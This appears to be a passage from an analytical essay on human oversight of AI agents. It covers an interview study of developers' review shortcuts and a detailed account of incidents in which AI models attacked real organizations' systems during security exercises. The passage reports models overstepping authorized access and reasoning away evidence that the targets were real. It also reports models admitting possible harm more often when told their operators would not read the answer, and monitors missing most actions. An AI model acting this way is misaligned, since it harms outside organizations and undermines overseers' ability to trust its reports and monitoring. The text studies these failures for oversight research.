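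Overseers who did step in during a run couldn't always correct the agent. One developer found that giving the agent the right context didn't help, and that the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. An overseer can see the problem, understand it and decide to act, but have no action available that works. Gaube and colleagues' framework covers this case by requiring an intervention to be feasible.

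When reviewing finished work, the developers relied on several shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

Relying on the plan or the tests replaces direct evidence with something quicker to check. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is closer to a reading problem. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Dhanorkar and colleagues don't consider such shortcuts lazy, because developers can't check everything. One developer trusted results more when two different agents agreed, but agreement is weak reassurance if the agents make the same errors.

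The researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at the researchers' own company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks. Watching an agent may be more worthwhile on longer tasks, but it would also take more effort.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that an intervention rate doesn't distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who merely reacted when it failed. They propose that independent auditors ask staff to explain their work without AI help, and that development stop if the staff can't. These audits would test the reading stage separately from the decision to approve.

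### One case through all three stages

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security exercises. The exercises used fictional targets, and the instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

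At first, both the people and the models seem to have wrongly believed that the exercise was sealed off from the internet. They then saw different evidence. The models kept encountering signs that the systems were real, but Anthropic discovered the first three incidents only by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search missed the fourth incident, which turned up in August.

In the incident Anthropic considers the most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 had evidence that it was acting on real systems but usually read it as part of the simulation. It described what it saw that way in 72% of its actions, didn't address whether it was real in 27%, and clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1%. When Anthropic's researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output on its own, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. The comparison isn't entirely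 fair, because the copies had to answer a direct question and the original didn't, but the original's silence explains only part of the gap.

Given the instructions, it was reasonable to have some doubt that the systems were real. Suppose the model started with odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After seven independent outputs, the odds would be 128 to 99 in favor of a real system, and the model took almost 1,900 actions. It explained all the signs at once by supposing that the simulation was very elaborate. That theory is hard to refute, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

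To study the action stage, the researchers edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, they added signs of a real system. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before.

This resembles the case of Reviewer C, who thought the code was probably defective but approved it anyway. When the researchers added a line to state explicitly that the system was on the public internet, the model always gave up its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to carry it out. One explanation is that the model's action rule required near-certainty before stopping. Another is that its statements didn't match its real beliefs.

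Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but for a different reason. It recognized the company was real and assumed the exercise included it. The table shows how often it acted against the company in replays.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
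| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already believed the company was real, so further proof of that made no difference, but information about permission did. Its main mistake was therefore a false belief about what it was allowed to do, which belongs to the reading stage. A scorecard would show two models attacking real systems, but the same correction wouldn't have stopped both.

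Another result doesn't fit the three stages well. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were part of its task, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three more of its own turns came after it. The model could still read the reminder in the second case, but its own activity seems to have kept it going.

Anthropic also tested whether an AI monitor that reviews transcripts would have caught the incidents. For Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, because the model's reasoning led it to read everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the actions and their results. It would have caught that incident only because the model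 noticed the harm and wrote about it.

### What an account written afterwards can establish

Anthropic's explanation changed within six weeks. After publishing *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July, the company regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said.

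Questioning a model afterwards is also inconclusive. The researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they presented the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read. The model's internal activity suggested doubts it hadn't expressed, but the tools used to examine that activity can produce false findings, and Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence.

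Edited replays are more informative because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. As in the substitution test, researchers change what the model sees or concludes and check whether its behavior changes. Replays can also show how much of an outcome was luck. The internal research model stopped attacking one company after recognizing that the company was real, but when researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Someone reading only the original transcript could mistake that lucky stop for a working safeguard. The model always stopped when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, and never stopped when they made the company look fictional.

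So the replays support the claim that believing the company was real made the model more likely to stop, but they don't establish why the original run went as it did. Each replay starts with a long record of the model's earlier behavior, which may itself make the model more likely to continue. In longer replays, another model also had to simulate the outside systems' responses, whereas Canale and Soulis could restore their artificial shop exactly.

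Even a perfect replay wouldn't identify a single cause if several changes would each have prevented the harm. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. They also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped at the first strong sign that the systems were real. We can't tell which of these failures to blame, just as we can't single out one cause for the verdict of Reviewer E, who would have decided differently after either of two changes. Anthropic found no single root cause in training either, although it thinks leaving out some exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries probably made Mythos 5 worse.

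Even when investigators agree on where a run failed, the remedy still needs testing. In the ReplayRCA autopsies, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model. It ranked eighth of 13 at repairing the failures, although the differences between models were too small for a reliable ranking. Canale and Soulis also note that the best place to intervene may not be where the failure began. A replay can show that rewriting an email would have saved a run without explaining why the worker wrote it badly.

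Anthropic's account is also limited because the company was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other models to classify what they wrote. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the transcripts and interview its staff.
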